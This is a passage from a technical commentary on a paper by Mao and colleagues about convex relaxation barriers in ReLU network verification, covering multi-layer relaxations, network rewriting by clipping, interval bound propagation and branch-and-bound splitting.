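with two ReLUs for each absolute value. As $x$ increases, the pair $(u_1, u_2)$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and then to $(2, 1)$. On this path $f$ is never below ½. But the convex hull of the path contains $(1, \tfrac12)$, the midpoint between its two ends, where $f$ is zero. Constraints on the next layer cannot exclude that point, because they relate only the values of that layer to its own inputs. The bound is therefore 0 instead of ½, and larger output weights make the error as large as one likes.

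Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem unless the relaxation spans all of the network's layers. If it covers only a fixed fraction of them, however close to 1, one can separate the two parts of the example with layers that pass their values on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no jointly relaxed group includes layers from both parts, and the same error returns. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and extend it to activations such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

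The barrier applies to particular networks, so rewriting the network may avoid it. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network and every polytope $X$ of inputs, another ReLU network computes the same function on $X$ and has exact bounds there under the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. The proof appends a few units that clip the output to its exact minimum and maximum on $X$. This requires knowing the minimum and maximum in advance, and Mao and colleagues say the transformation is not practical.

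They present this as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, but the comparison uses two different standards. Their theorem needs exact bounds on one set $X$, while the impossibility result for $\max$ requires them on every box. On one box, clipping makes even IBP exact. In the running example on the interval from −1 to 1, replace the margin $m$ by

$$0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.5).$$

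The function is unchanged there, because $m$ is never below 0.5. IBP's interval for $m$, from −0.5 to 1.5, becomes the exact interval from 0.5 to 1.5. On the smaller box from −0.5 to 0.5, however, IBP still gives a lower bound of 0.5, although the true minimum is 1. The function $\max(x, y)$ is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, because a single network for it is exact on all boxes.

In the current version of the paper, Mao and colleagues state that they have formalised all its results and proofs in Lean using Paper Formalizer. A machine check gives strong assurance that the theorems follow from their definitions, but it doesn't establish whether two theorems with different definitions of exactness can be fairly compared.

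Splitting the input set, as branch and bound does, also restores exact bounds. Mao and colleagues show that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece if the piece is a convex polytope and remains one after each affine layer. In their one-input example, splitting at $x = 0$ is enough because each half maps to a straight line segment. The two units that compute $|u_2 - \tfrac12|$ are still unstable on the right half, so a procedure that stops only when every unit is stable would have to split again at $x = \tfrac12$.

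They prove that this relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation with that stopping rule, and give an example where both the number of pieces and the running time are exponentially smaller than with DeepPoly. The general result covers only the number of pieces, not the running time, and finding a joint convex hull takes a lot of computation for large layers. The result is also about exact bounds, which aren't needed to prove robustness.
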